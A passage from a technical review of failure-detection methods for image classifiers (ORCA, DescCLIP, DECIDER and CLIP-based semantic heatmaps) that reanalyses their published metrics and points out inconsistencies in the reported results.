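Keeping only the order discards how far apart the similarities are. Suppose every car concept has a similarity of 25.1, every ship concept 25.0 and every truck concept 24.9. Both versions of ORCA then give "car" the highest possible score, 1.00, because the car concepts fill the top four places. DescCLIP gives it 37%, barely above the one third for a pure guess among three classes, and DescCLIP's score is clearly better here. Ranking probably helps when errors show up as a few strong matches from other classes, and hurts when they show up as all the classes matching about equally well.

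ORCA also has stricter requirements for the concept lists. They all have to be the same length, because a class with a longer list would have more chances to reach the top $K$. Concepts that two classes share can also cause errors. If "wings" is on the lists for both bird and plane and each copy keeps its own place in the ranking, the two copies tie, and one of the places goes to the wrong class even when the label is right. If part of an object is out of view, concepts from other classes may take the places that the missing parts would have filled, so the truck seen from the front would tend to get a low score even when CLIP labels it correctly.

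### Results on five datasets

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORCA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, EuroSAT and RESISC45, a set of 31,500 satellite images covering 45 kinds of scene. They used two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-101 image network and one with a ViT-B/32. Their nine baselines combine three ways of labelling an image with three confidence scores. The labels come from plain class names ("zero-shot"), from an average over many sentence templates ("ensemble") or from DescCLIP, and the scores are MSP, ODIN and DOCTOR. None of the baselines requires training the network.

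The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, in percent, for the ViT-B/32 version. It leaves out the ensemble and the baselines that use ODIN or DOCTOR.

| Dataset | Zero-shot with MSP | DescCLIP with MSP | ORCA-B | ORCA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.92 / 58.66 | 89.28 / 58.77 | 87.34 / 50.52 | 89.00 / 52.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.15 / 71.09 | 82.54 / 67.38 | 83.35 / 67.35 | 83.40 / 67.00 |
| ImageNet | 79.44 / 72.91 | 80.77 / 71.34 | 80.77 / 69.19 | 80.91 / 71.70 |
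| EuroSAT | 76.42 / 80.24 | 73.93 / 77.54 | 76.20 / 77.80 | 77.55 / 71.29 |
| RESISC45 | 77.92 / 80.35 | 77.47 / 82.25 | 77.71 / 86.31 | 78.24 / 76.52 |

In their abstract, Nguyen and colleagues report that ORCA cuts the false positive rate by 3.7% on ImageNet and 9.0% on EuroSAT. These are percentage-point drops in FPR95 relative to zero-shot CLIP with MSP, from 72.91 to 69.19 and from 80.24 to 71.29. The ImageNet result comes from ORCA-B and the EuroSAT result from ORCA-R, so neither version achieves both improvements. On each of these datasets, the other version does slightly worse than DescCLIP with MSP.

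DescCLIP with MSP is the more informative comparison because it uses the same concepts as ORCA. Both methods benefit from any labels or manual work that went into choosing the concepts, so the difference between them comes from ranking the concepts instead of averaging them. Compared with DescCLIP, ORCA lowered FPR95 by 2.15 points on ImageNet and 6.25 on EuroSAT. AUROC on ImageNet rose only from 80.77% to 80.91% with ORCA-R and did not change with ORCA-B. On CIFAR-100, using concepts lowered FPR95 by 3.71 points, and ranking them lowered it by at most another 0.38. Ranking helped most on EuroSAT, where averaging the concepts had lowered AUROC by 2.5 points compared with plain class names, and ORCA-R raised it by 3.6.

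The improvement in FPR95 also depends on the version of CLIP. With ViT-B/32, ORCA-R averages 67.8% over the five datasets, against 71.5% for DescCLIP with MSP. With ResNet-101, the averages are 74.8% and 75.4%, so the gap shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.6. The average gain in AUROC is about one point with either network.

ORCA-B is sometimes clearly worse than the baselines. On RESISC45 with ViT-B/32, its FPR95 is 86.31%, six points above zero-shot MSP and four above DescCLIP. With ResNet-101 it is 90.41%, compared with 79.78% for DescCLIP with MSP. ORCA-R never does so badly. Nguyen and colleagues claim that it beats every baseline on every measure on satellite images, but their results show three exceptions. With ResNet-101, its FPR95 is slightly higher than that of DescCLIP with MSP on both satellite datasets (by 0.04 and 0.53 points), and with ViT-B/32 its AUROC on RESISC45 is slightly lower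 than that of the ensemble with MSP. They also claim that concept methods consistently have a higher AUROC than the other models on natural images, but on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-101, zero-shot MSP reaches 80.72%, more than DescCLIP and both versions of ORCA.

Some of the other baselines were probably easier to beat than they should have been. ODIN ran at a temperature of 1000, which suits OOD detection better than detecting wrong labels, and its AUROC on ImageNet is about nine points below MSP's. The template ensemble looks weak too. With ViT-B/32 it labels 59.2% of ImageNet correctly, whereas Menon and Vondrick report 63.4% for the same network with 80 templates that CLIP's designers wrote for ImageNet. Against those templates, the accuracy advantage of Menon and Vondrick's descriptions shrank from 4.5 points to 0.39. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the ensemble detects errors less well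 because templates are less diverse than concepts, but a better set of templates would have tested that idea more fairly.

### A lower FPR95 with the same AUROC

FPR95 can improve while AUROC stays the same or falls, because AUROC covers every threshold and FPR95 describes only one lenient threshold, at which the system accepts nearly all correct predictions. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/32, ORCA-B has a better FPR95 than DescCLIP with MSP (about eight points lower) but a worse AUROC (about two points lower). ORCA-B must therefore separate correct from incorrect predictions less well at some stricter thresholds.

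This fits how the scores work. An image scores 1.00 whenever its top $K$ concepts all belong to one class, and neither version of ORCA can rank those images against each other. On an easy dataset, many images may score 1.00, including a number of confident mistakes. MSP still distinguishes a score of 0.97 from one of 0.999. So someone who can send only a few images for human review has some reason to prefer ORCA to DescCLIP, at least with ViT-B/32. Accepting only the safest half of the predictions would require knowing the error rate in that half, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 gives.

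### The number of concepts and the weights

Nguyen and colleagues tested $K$ = 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts per class on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32. AUROC tended to rise and FPR95 to fall as $K$ grew, and ORCA-R had a lower FPR95 than DescCLIP at every value. At $K = 20$, its lead over DescCLIP with MSP was only 0.38 points. The best results came at the largest value tested, so the best $K$ may be higher.

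However, the experiment changes two things at once, because $K$ in ORCA is both the number of concepts per class and the number of places that count. More concepts give more evidence about each class, while more places make the method less sensitive to a single odd match. Testing these separately, for example by keeping 20 concepts per class and counting only the top 10 places, would be useful for a system with a human reader.

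They also used EuroSAT to compare several ways of weighting the places in the ranking. Logarithmic weights did best and exponential weights did worst. Weights that decline steeply rely too much on the first place. If each place weighs $1/e$ times as much as the one above it and $K = 4$, the first place has a weight of 0.64, more than the other three together. In the order ship, car, car, truck, the single ship concept would decide the label and supply the whole score. A single CLIP similarity is too unreliable for that, because the model often misjudges individual attributes. Equal weights are the other extreme, and amount to ORCA-B. On EuroSAT with ViT-B/32, logarithmic weights give an FPR95 of 71.29%, compared with 77.80% for equal weights.

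EuroSAT is also where ORCA-R has its largest advantage. If the weights were compared on the same images as the main results, choosing the logarithm would have slightly favoured ORCA-R on that dataset. The improvement on RESISC45 is better evidence that the weights help. There, replacing equal weights with logarithmic ones lowers FPR95 by about ten points with either network.

### Tied scores

ORCA-B can give only $K$ different scores, because the predicted class takes up between one and $K$ of the places. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite datasets, there are only ten possible scores for thousands of images, so many right and wrong predictions have the same score.

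The standard way to compute AUROC breaks ties at random, so a right and a wrong prediction with equal scores count as half a success on average. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) defines the measure this way. Suppose a picture of a car gives the order car, car, ship, truck, and a picture of a ship gives the order ship, car, car, truck. ORCA-R ranks the pair correctly and earns a full point, but ORCA-B scores both at 0.50 and earns half a point.

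The published results fit this explanation. ORCA-R has a higher AUROC than ORCA-B in all ten combinations of dataset and network. The average gap is about 1.4 points on the datasets with $K = 10$ and less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where $K$ is 20 or 25 and ties should be rarer. The order of the concepts may also carry information, and these results cannot separate the two effects.

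Ties affect FPR95 more, since no threshold may exist that accepts exactly 95% of the right predictions. Suppose ORCA-B has these results around the relevant point:

| Threshold | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 97% | 60% |

A strict reading of "at least 95%" gives an FPR95 of 60%, while drawing a straight line between the two points gives 54%. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on models of where species live, describes such diagonal lines as the usual result of tied scores. They correspond to accepting a random part of the images at the tied score, which a real system could do but probably would not. The gap of six percentage points is larger than most of the differences between ORCA and DescCLIP, and Nguyen and colleagues do not say in their main text which convention they used.

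This may be why ORCA-B's FPR95 is erratic when $K$ is 10. On RESISC45 with ViT-B/32, it is only half a point worse than ORCA-R in AUROC but almost ten points worse in FPR95. A strict threshold that falls just on the wrong side of a large group of tied scores would have that effect.

ORCA-B's prediction itself can also be tied. If the top four concepts are ship, ship, car and car, the two labels are equally good, and Nguyen and colleagues do not specify how ORCA-B picks one. A different rule would change the label on some images, which would change both the accuracy and the set of errors. ORCA-R would choose ship, with 0.626 against 0.374 for car. These are good reasons for anyone building such a detector to start with ORCA-R, or at least to break ORCA-B's ties by mean similarity.

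### How certain the differences are

Nguyen and colleagues give no error bars. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) note in *FailSAE* that ORCA involves no training, so repeated runs on the same images and concepts give identical results. But a different sample of test images would give different numbers. *FailSAE* also re-runs both versions on a mixture of clean, corrupted and attacked images, with much weaker results on ImageNet.

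If the ImageNet test covered all 50,000 validation images, about 18,400 predictions were wrong, and the standard error of an AUROC near 81% is roughly 0.2 points. DescCLIP and ORCA-R differ by only 0.14 points. Since both methods ran on the same images, chance affects them in similar ways and the difference may be more certain than either figure alone, but it is still too small to rely on. FPR95 could vary by a point or so in either direction, so ORCA-B's reduction of 2.15 points is probably real, whereas the 0.36 points by which ORCA-R is worse than DescCLIP could be chance. On CIFAR-10, a test set of 10,000 images would contain only about 1,000 errors, so the uncertainty in FPR95 is nearer four points. Both versions of ORCA still have an advantage over DescCLIP there, but the results give little evidence about which version is better.

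The choice of concepts is probably a larger source of uncertainty. The final concepts for CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT were chosen by hand, and other people would have picked different ones. When Roth and colleagues drew a random set of descriptions and gave the same set to every class, accuracy on EuroSAT varied by about 2.7 points either way between draws, compared with 0.2 on ImageNet. Results on EuroSAT, where ORCA-R looks best, therefore depend heavily on the wording. Repeating the test with several independently chosen concept lists would take little compute, because it requires no training.

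### Different labels, different errors

Another difficulty with all these comparisons is that ORCA changes the predicted labels as well as the scores. Zero-shot CLIP, DescCLIP, ORCA-B and ORCA-R each predict classes differently, so each detector has to find a different set of errors.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, treat this as a basic flaw in the usual evaluation. A method that alters the classifier in effect creates its own test set, and extra mistakes that are easy to spot can raise its AUROC. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC, as Nguyen and colleagues do, makes such effects visible but doesn't establish how to weigh one against the other. Jaeger and colleagues recommend a single measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. Both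 better labels and a better ranking lower it. The published figures for ORCA don't include the individual image scores needed to calculate it.

ORCA's accuracy is close to DescCLIP's on the natural images and higher on the satellite ones, so its failure-detection results do not seem to benefit from bad labels. But its better labels make it hard to tell how good the score is. On EuroSAT with ViT-B/32, accuracy is 41.1% for zero-shot CLIP, 48.5% for DescCLIP and 50.0% for ORCA-R. At the FPR95 threshold, zero-shot CLIP with MSP accepts wrong labels on 47% of all images and ORCA-R on 36%. With ORCA-R's labels but the baseline's FPR95 of 80.24%, the figure would have been 40%, so more than half of the improvement comes from labelling more images correctly. Even methods with equal accuracy, such as DescCLIP and ORCA-R on ImageNet (both 63.2%), may mislabel different images.

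A fairer test of the score would hold the labels fixed. One could take DescCLIP's label $y$ for every image and compute the share of the top $K$ concepts that belong to $y$:

$$g_y(x) = \frac{|A_{\text{top-}K} \cap A_y|}{K}$$

MSP and this score would then be evaluated on the same errors, so any difference in AUROC would be due to the ranking alone. Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a test. The formula also allows the label $y$ to come from a separate classifier, in which case the score would measure how well CLIP's top concepts fit that classifier's label. ORCA as published scores only its own predicted labels.

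## Checking an ordinary classifier through a vision-language model

Most classifiers in use have no text network. A ResNet18, a common small image classifier, turns each image into 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer turns these into class logits. Some versions of CLIP also represent the word "wheels" as 512 numbers, but the two models were trained separately, so the cosine similarity between the ResNet's features and CLIP's numbers is meaningless. Checking the ResNet's label against concepts therefore requires either connecting its features to CLIP's space or running CLIP on the same image and comparing the two labels.

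*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) trains another network to connect the classifier to a vision-language model. Hu and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and fit a linear map from its features to CLIP's. Running CLIP alongside the classifier requires no new method, and it does far better than the linear map on the one dataset where published figures allow a comparison.

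### DECIDER trains a second model on attributes

Some of the errors DECIDER is meant to catch come from spurious correlations. Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds, is a standard test for them. In its training images, the background tends to match the type of bird, so a classifier may rely on the background and mislabel a water bird standing on land.

Subramanyam and colleagues train a network that they call the Prior Induced Model, or PIM, to label the same images by way of attributes:

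1. GPT-3 lists visual attributes for each class. For Waterbirds, the prompt asks for 100 two-word phrases about things like feet, beak and plumage. For CelebA, a set of celebrity faces to sort into blond and not blond, it asks for 25.
2. CLIP's text network turns every attribute into a vector, which stays fixed from then on.
3. PIM takes the output of the classifier's first block of layers and passes it through its own versions of the later blocks. A new last layer produces a vector $z$ of the same length as the text vectors.
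4. PIM computes the cosine similarity between $z$ and every attribute. It reduces these to one number per class, either the mean or the maximum, and a softmax turns those numbers into class probabilities.
5. Training adjusts PIM until the probabilities fit the true labels. An image counts double if the classifier labels it correctly and PIM does not, and 1.5 times if both are wrong.

PIM also trains on altered images. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and AugMix blends several distorted versions of the same image.

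CLIP's image network plays no part in any of this. CLIP supplies only the text vectors, so what PIM learns about the look of a water bird comes from the labelled training images and from starting weights learned on ImageNet. The training doesn't check individual attributes either, because its only target is the class. With the mean, the individual attributes even drop out of the calculation. If $e_1, \dots, e_K$ are the attribute vectors of one class, scaled to length 1, then

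$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(z, e_k) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} \cdot \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k\right)$$

The bracketed term on the right is a fixed vector, the average of the class's attributes, so PIM can learn to match it without distinguishing attributes such as feet and beaks. Taking the maximum instead keeps the attributes separate, but one good match is enough for a high class score.

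### The score and the threshold

DECIDER flags an image when the classifier and PIM disagree. It measures disagreement by cross-entropy:

$$s(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log q_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$ and $q_c$ is PIM's. A high $s(x)$ means the two disagree, so a detector that flags low scores has to use $-s(x)$.

The description of this score doesn't match the formula. Subramanyam and colleagues describe PIM as the reference distribution, which normally means the one that supplies the weights outside the logarithm. In the formula, the classifier supplies them. Subramanyam and colleagues left the mismatch in the version published at the ECCV conference. It can change which images the detector flags, as two invented two-class images show:

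| Image | Classifier | PIM | Score by the formula | Score with PIM as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.85 |
| B | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.51 |

The formula makes B the more suspicious image, although PIM also gives the classifier's label a high probability. With PIM as the reference, A is more suspicious because the classifier's confidence is very high and PIM's is not. This seems to suit the purpose of catching confident mistakes better. But the formula is also reasonable. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the weighting distribution plus a term that is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the formula makes DECIDER's score the classifier's own entropy, which is also one of the baselines, plus a penalty for disagreement with PIM. A builder should check the public code to see which version it computes.

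The threshold comes from a labelled validation set. If the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 validation images, the threshold accepts the 900 images with the least disagreement and flags the other 100. On that set the number of flags equals the number of errors, so there are as many false alarms as missed errors. This balance holds only while the classifier stays about as accurate as it was on the validation set.

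### What DECIDER catches

Subramanyam and colleagues report no AUROC or FPR95. They give failure recall, the share of wrong predictions that the detector flags, and success recall, the share of right predictions that it accepts. They combine the two in the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. If $a$ is the number of wrong predictions flagged, $b$ the number of right ones flagged, $c$ the number of wrong ones accepted and $d$ the number of right ones accepted, then

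$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

MCC is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that flags at random. It is negative if the detector flags correct predictions at a higher rate than wrong ones.

On Waterbirds, for example, the classifier is right on 75.06% of the images, so it makes about 249 errors per 1,000 images. DECIDER with the maximum flags 151 of these errors and 107 correct predictions, for an MCC of 0.46. Entropy, the best of the simple baselines, flags 121 errors and 149 correct predictions, for an MCC of 0.28. DECIDER catches more errors with fewer false alarms, so a more lenient or stricter threshold can't explain the improvement.

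The table gives failure recall, success recall and MCC, in that order. The baseline is the best of MSP, entropy and energy by MCC.

| Dataset | Best baseline | DECIDER, mean | DECIDER, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.488 / 0.802 / 0.283 | 0.530 / 0.831 / 0.358 | 0.606 / 0.858 / 0.460 |
| CelebA | 0.429 / 0.962 / 0.368 | 0.544 / 0.970 / 0.493 | 0.439 / 0.962 / 0.374 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.430 / 0.920 / 0.343 | 0.599 / 0.947 / 0.544 | 0.578 / 0.955 / 0.553 |
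| CIFAR-100 | 0.689 / 0.811 / 0.514 | 0.795 / 0.744 / 0.527 | 0.793 / 0.747 / 0.529 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.776 / 0.616 / 0.377 | 0.851 / 0.539 / 0.401 | 0.845 / 0.551 / 0.402 |

The large gains are on the top three datasets, whose training images have a known skew. In CelebA, hair colour correlates with gender, and the training set for cats and dogs has 5,989 cats but 19,966 dogs. CIFAR-100 has no such skew, and DECIDER's MCC is only 0.529 there, against 0.514 for entropy. DECIDER catches more errors than entropy on CIFAR-100 but also flags more correct predictions. Lowering the entropy threshold for flagging might give much the same result, and recalls at a single threshold cannot rule that out.

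On CIFAR-100-C, which consists of CIFAR-100 images with artificial damage such as noise, DECIDER with the maximum accepts only 55% of the correct predictions. At the classifier's reported accuracy of 31.84%, DECIDER would accept about 281 of 1,000 predictions, and 106 of those would be wrong. According to the project page, DECIDER consistently beats the baselines on all metrics and all benchmarks, but its success recalls on both CIFAR datasets contradict this.

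The choice between mean and maximum matters, because the maximum is clearly better on Waterbirds and the mean is clearly better on CelebA, where the maximum beats the energy score by less than 0.01. Someone building a detector has to choose before seeing the test results, and the mean looks safer. With features from the classifier's early layers, it has a higher MCC than MSP, entropy and energy in every setting that Subramanyam and colleagues tabulate.

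Those settings include PACS, which has seven classes in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). The classifier and PIM were trained on a single style each time, and the threshold was set on that style too. With training on sketches and testing on photographs, DECIDER with the mean caught 97% of the errors but also rejected 87% of the correct predictions. With training on photographs and testing on cartoons, it caught 47% of the errors and rejected 34% of the correct predictions, for an MCC of 0.10. The baselines did worse. None of these detectors would be much use on a new style without a new threshold, and setting one requires labelled images in that style.

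Subramanyam and colleagues also ran two larger tests of this kind, on ImageNet-Sketch and on DomainNet, a dataset of 345 classes in several styles, but they report only failure recall. On ImageNet-Sketch, their method scores 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the best baseline. When a classifier trained on DomainNet's photographs labels clip art, the method scores 0.84, compared with 0.68. A detector that flagged every image would score 1.00, so these results mean little without the matching success recalls.

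PIM is also a classifier, and on Waterbirds it is more accurate than the one it checks (82.11% against 75.06%). Using PIM's labels instead would reduce errors from 249 to 179 per 1,000 images without sending any images to a person, so anyone who can train a PIM could consider replacing the classifier with it. On ImageNet-Sketch, PIM is slightly less accurate than the classifier (22.49% against 23.57%), so its value would have to come from its disagreements with the classifier.

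### How much the attributes contribute

To test how much DECIDER depends on GPT-3's lists, Subramanyam and colleagues retrained PIM with damaged Waterbirds lists. They either added five randomly chosen attributes of the other class to each list or removed five attributes at random.

| Detector | Failure recall | Success recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| DECIDER, original lists | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
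| DECIDER, five wrong attributes added | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| DECIDER, five attributes removed | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the method is robust because it still beats entropy, but both kinds of damage removed around two thirds of its advantage. That is a steep drop if the lists had close to the 100 phrases per class that the prompt requests. Because they give only one figure per setting, it is hard to tell whether a few attributes matter a great deal or results vary widely between training runs.

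The test with added attributes seems to show that the meaning of the words matters, though the result could also come from texts shared between the two classes' lists. A shared text has the same similarity to the image for both classes, so when it is the best match, taking the maximum gives them equal scores. Shared nonsense phrases would blur the classes in the same way. A better test, also missing here, would replace every attribute with random words, as Roth and colleagues did for CLIP's zero-shot classification.

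The altered training images contribute at least as much to DECIDER's error detection as the attributes do. On CIFAR-100, its MCC is 0.53 when the training images are altered with CutMix and AugMix but 0.27 when they aren't, and plain MSP reaches 0.49. A fair control would train a second network with the same altered images and the same extra weight on errors, but with an ordinary output layer instead of the attribute vectors. If that network detected errors equally well, the attributes would be useful only for explaining why an image was flagged.

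The paper's closest comparison to DECIDER is an ensemble of five classifiers that differ only in their random starting point. DECIDER detected errors better than disagreement within the ensemble did on Waterbirds, CelebA, and cats and dogs. This is plausible because classifiers trained the same way on the same skewed images will tend to learn the same shortcut. The result shows that DECIDER's advantage comes from more than just comparing predictions between models, but not which of its components is responsible.

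PIM also works better when it branches off from the classifier early. Subramanyam and colleagues got the best results with features from the first or second block of a ResNet18. With a ViT-B/16 classifier on Waterbirds, the MCC with the maximum was 0.42 when PIM branched off after the first layer and 0.30 after the ninth. They suggest that early layers carry less of the bias. A simpler reason may be that when PIM shares most of its layers with the classifier, its predictions can't differ much from the classifier's.

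### Mapping features into CLIP's space

Hu and colleagues studied a ResNet18 that sorts images into the ten classes of RIVAL10. It learned its features from all of ImageNet, and only its last layer was trained on RIVAL10. They treated everything before that layer as the encoder, which turns an image into features, and the last layer as the head, which turns the features into a label.

To connect the features to text, they fit an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's feature vector for image $x$ and $u(x)$ is the vector from CLIP's image network, the map $r(f(x)) = M f(x) + d$ minimises the average squared distance over the training images:

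$$\min_{M, d} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert M f(x_i) + d - u(x_i) \rVert^2$$

This step needs images but no labels. CLIP's image network only has to run on the training images. After that, one matrix multiplication estimates the vector CLIP would have produced for a new image.

There is no obvious reason why a linear map should work between networks trained so differently. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) introduced the technique after finding that one linear layer translates well between quite diverse models. With the translated features, ordinary image networks became good zero-shot classifiers, at times more accurate than CLIP. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to describe a classifier's decisions in words. For the ResNet18, the map accounts for 78.6% of the variance in CLIP's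 vectors on the test images, which is a good fit but still loses about a fifth of the variance.

### Semantic heatmaps

Once the features are in CLIP's space, Hu and colleagues compare concepts in pairs. The predicate "wheels > wings" is true for an image if its translated vector is more similar to the text vector for "wheels" than to the one for "wings". Each concept's text vector is an average over several captions. The 18 attributes of RIVAL10 give 18 × 18 = 324 predicates, and a grid of their values for one image is called a semantic heatmap.

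The grid's 324 predicates amount to only 153 separate comparisons. The 18 on the diagonal compare an attribute with itself and are always false, and the rest come in opposite pairs such as "wheels > wings" and "wings > wheels". The order of the 18 similarities determines all of these comparisons, so a single image's heatmap is equivalent to a ranking of the concepts. ORCA uses a similar ranking, but this one describes the features of a separate classifier.

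To detect errors, Hu and colleagues compare a new heatmap with past ones. For each class, they summarize the images that the classifier correctly gave that label by keeping the predicates that hold for at least 60% of them. They make a second summary in the same way from the images that the classifier wrongly gave that label. At run time, they measure the new heatmap's overlap with each summary by intersection over union (IoU), the number of predicates true in both divided by the number true in at least one. The system flags the prediction if the overlap with the summary of errors is larger.

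With three concepts, the calculation for the label "truck" might go like this (the values are invented):

| Heatmap | Predicates that hold | IoU with a new image that ranks metallic, wheels, wings |
|---|---|---|
| Past correct trucks | wheels > metallic, wheels > wings, metallic > wings | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Past errors labelled truck | metallic > wheels, metallic > wings | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The new image satisfies "metallic > wheels", "metallic > wings" and "wheels > wings". It matches "wheels" better than "wings", as a truck should, but the system flags it because it resembles the past errors more than the past successes.

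This detector needs labelled errors for every class, and a good classifier makes few. The ResNet18 mislabels 163 of about 5,000 test images. Hu and colleagues used three quarters of these errors, about twelve per class, for the summaries and had about 41 left for testing.

### Conflicting results for the heatmaps

In their introduction, Hu and colleagues claim a detection accuracy of about 80%, both for ordinary misclassifications and for adversarial images, meaning images with tiny deliberate changes that fool the classifier. Their detailed results for misclassifications don't support this. The total row gives 16.3% of errors caught and 95.1% of right predictions accepted. The figures for single classes look very different:

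| Predicted class | Errors caught | Right predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 80% | 61.0% |
| Car | 50% | 84.6% |
| Plane | 100% | 92.1% |
| Ship | 50% | 42.7% |
| Cat | 100% | 93.8% |
| Dog | 75% | 86.7% |
| Equine | 50% | 7.7% |
| Deer | 66.7% | 85.5% |
| Frog | 66.7% | 71.8% |
| Bird | 100% | 96.1% |
| Total, as reported | 16.3% | 95.1% |

These numbers cannot all describe the same detector. The total share of errors caught is a weighted average of the class figures, so it must lie between 50% and 100%. The total for correct predictions would have to be well below 95.1%, since only birds exceed that. Hu and colleagues attribute the weak total to the small number of errors behind the summaries, but this doesn't explain why the totals are inconsistent with the class figures. They may have computed the total differently, for instance with one pair of summaries for all classes.

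Neither set of figures describes a good detector. If the total row is correct, the system catches about 7 of the 41 test errors and wrongly flags about 59 of roughly 1,200 correct predictions. If the class figures are correct, their unweighted averages are 74% and 72%, or about 30 errors caught and more than 330 false alarms. For horses and similar animals, the system would flag 92% of correct predictions. The class figures also rest on very few images, so the 80% for trucks could be four errors out of five.

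The results on adversarial images are better, and the 80% claim may come mainly from them. For a mixture of attacks, the system caught 63.1% of the altered images and accepted 84.7% of the clean ones. Altered images are easy to make in large numbers, so the summaries in this case are based on far more examples.

### Errors in the encoder and errors in the head

Hu and colleagues also use the map to find which part of the classifier caused an error. For each error, they apply zero-shot classification to both the vector from CLIP's image network and the translated vector from the ResNet18, and they keep only the images that CLIP labels correctly. If the translated vector gives a wrong label, the classifier's features probably misrepresent the image, and the error comes from the encoder. If it also gives the correct label, the features were good enough and the error comes from the head.

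CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 images that the classifier got wrong. Of these 145 errors, 61 were encoder errors and 84 were head errors. For example, one ship photograph that the classifier labeled as a dog still came out as "ship" after translation, which makes it a head error. The split suggests which part to repair, which is useful because retraining the last layer takes much less compute than retraining the whole network.

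To check the method, they damaged the network by randomising some of its weights. When they damaged the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. These results are convincing, but when they damaged only the third of the encoder's four groups of layers, the method attributed 3,064 errors to the head and 1,183 to the encoder. It can evidently get the location wrong when the damage is confined to one part of the encoder. The map is also imperfect, so some errors attributed to the encoder may be mistakes in translation.

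The heatmaps show which concepts the errors involve. The truck errors comprised 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors. Across all predicates, the encoder errors differed from correctly labelled trucks by 0.115 on average and the head errors by 0.077, which is expected if only the encoder errors involve bad features. The largest differences, between 0.25 and 0.45, were mostly in predicates about "wheels" and "text". However, with only eight encoder errors, a single image changes the share that satisfy a predicate by 0.125.

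Comparing the classifier's label with the label from the translated features could also be a simpler way to detect errors than the heatmaps. In each of the 84 head errors, the translated features give the right label and the classifier gives a wrong one, so the comparison would catch all 84, and therefore at least 52% of the 163 errors. It requires one matrix multiplication and ten similarity computations per image. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the translated features mislabel images that the classifier gets right, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

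### Flagging every disagreement with CLIP

An even simpler detector runs CLIP on the image itself and flags the prediction if CLIP's zero-shot label is different. Hu and colleagues mention this option but do not evaluate it. Their counts are enough to do so. Let $e$ be the classifier's error rate, $v$ CLIP's error rate and $b$ the share of images that both mislabel. Then

$$\text{errors caught} \ge \frac{e - b}{e}, \qquad \text{right predictions flagged} = \frac{v - b}{1 - e}$$

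The left side is a minimum because two wrong labels may also differ from each other.

On RIVAL10, the classifier makes 163 errors, and CLIP is right on 145 of those images. Flagging images where the two disagree therefore catches at least 89% of the errors. CLIP's accuracy is 98.79%, or about 60 errors on 5,000 images. Eighteen of those are on images the classifier also gets wrong, so this detector would wrongly flag about 42 of the classifier's correct predictions, or 0.9%. Its MCC is at least 0.82. It uses no attributes, past errors or training, and it performs far better than the heatmap method under either interpretation of the heatmap results.

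Using CLIP's labels instead of the classifier's would cut the errors from 163 to 60. Accepting only labels on which CLIP and the classifier agree would be better still, leaving at most 18 errors among about 4,800 accepted images, an error rate below 0.4%.

Hu and colleagues favor heatmaps because they consider CLIP too computationally heavy to run on every image, whereas their method needs only the linear map. They give no timings. They may well be right for a small device that has to label video in real time, but a system that sends doubtful images to a person can usually run a second network.

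### When CLIP makes a good checker

Subramanyam and colleagues tried something similar, replacing PIM with CLIP's zero-shot classifier and keeping the rest of DECIDER, but it failed completely. The MCC was −0.01 with class names and 0.02 with attributes, against 0.46 for PIM, the same value as in their Waterbirds results. They explain that CLIP's visual features, and how these relate to the attributes, can differ greatly from the classifier's, which makes disagreement uninformative. This can't be true in general, because CLIP and the ResNet18 were also trained separately, and the RIVAL10 counts show that their disagreements are highly informative.

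The better explanation is that CLIP itself has trouble with Waterbirds. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023) tested the ViT-B/32 version, which DECIDER uses, on the four combinations of bird and background. CLIP classified 80.7% of all images correctly, but only 27.9% in the worst combination. A larger version, ViT-L/14, has the same weakness. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that its accuracy is 88.2% on average and 26.5% in the worst group. CLIP therefore tends to fail on the same kind of image that misleads the classifier, and when both choose the same wrong label, there is no disagreement to detect.

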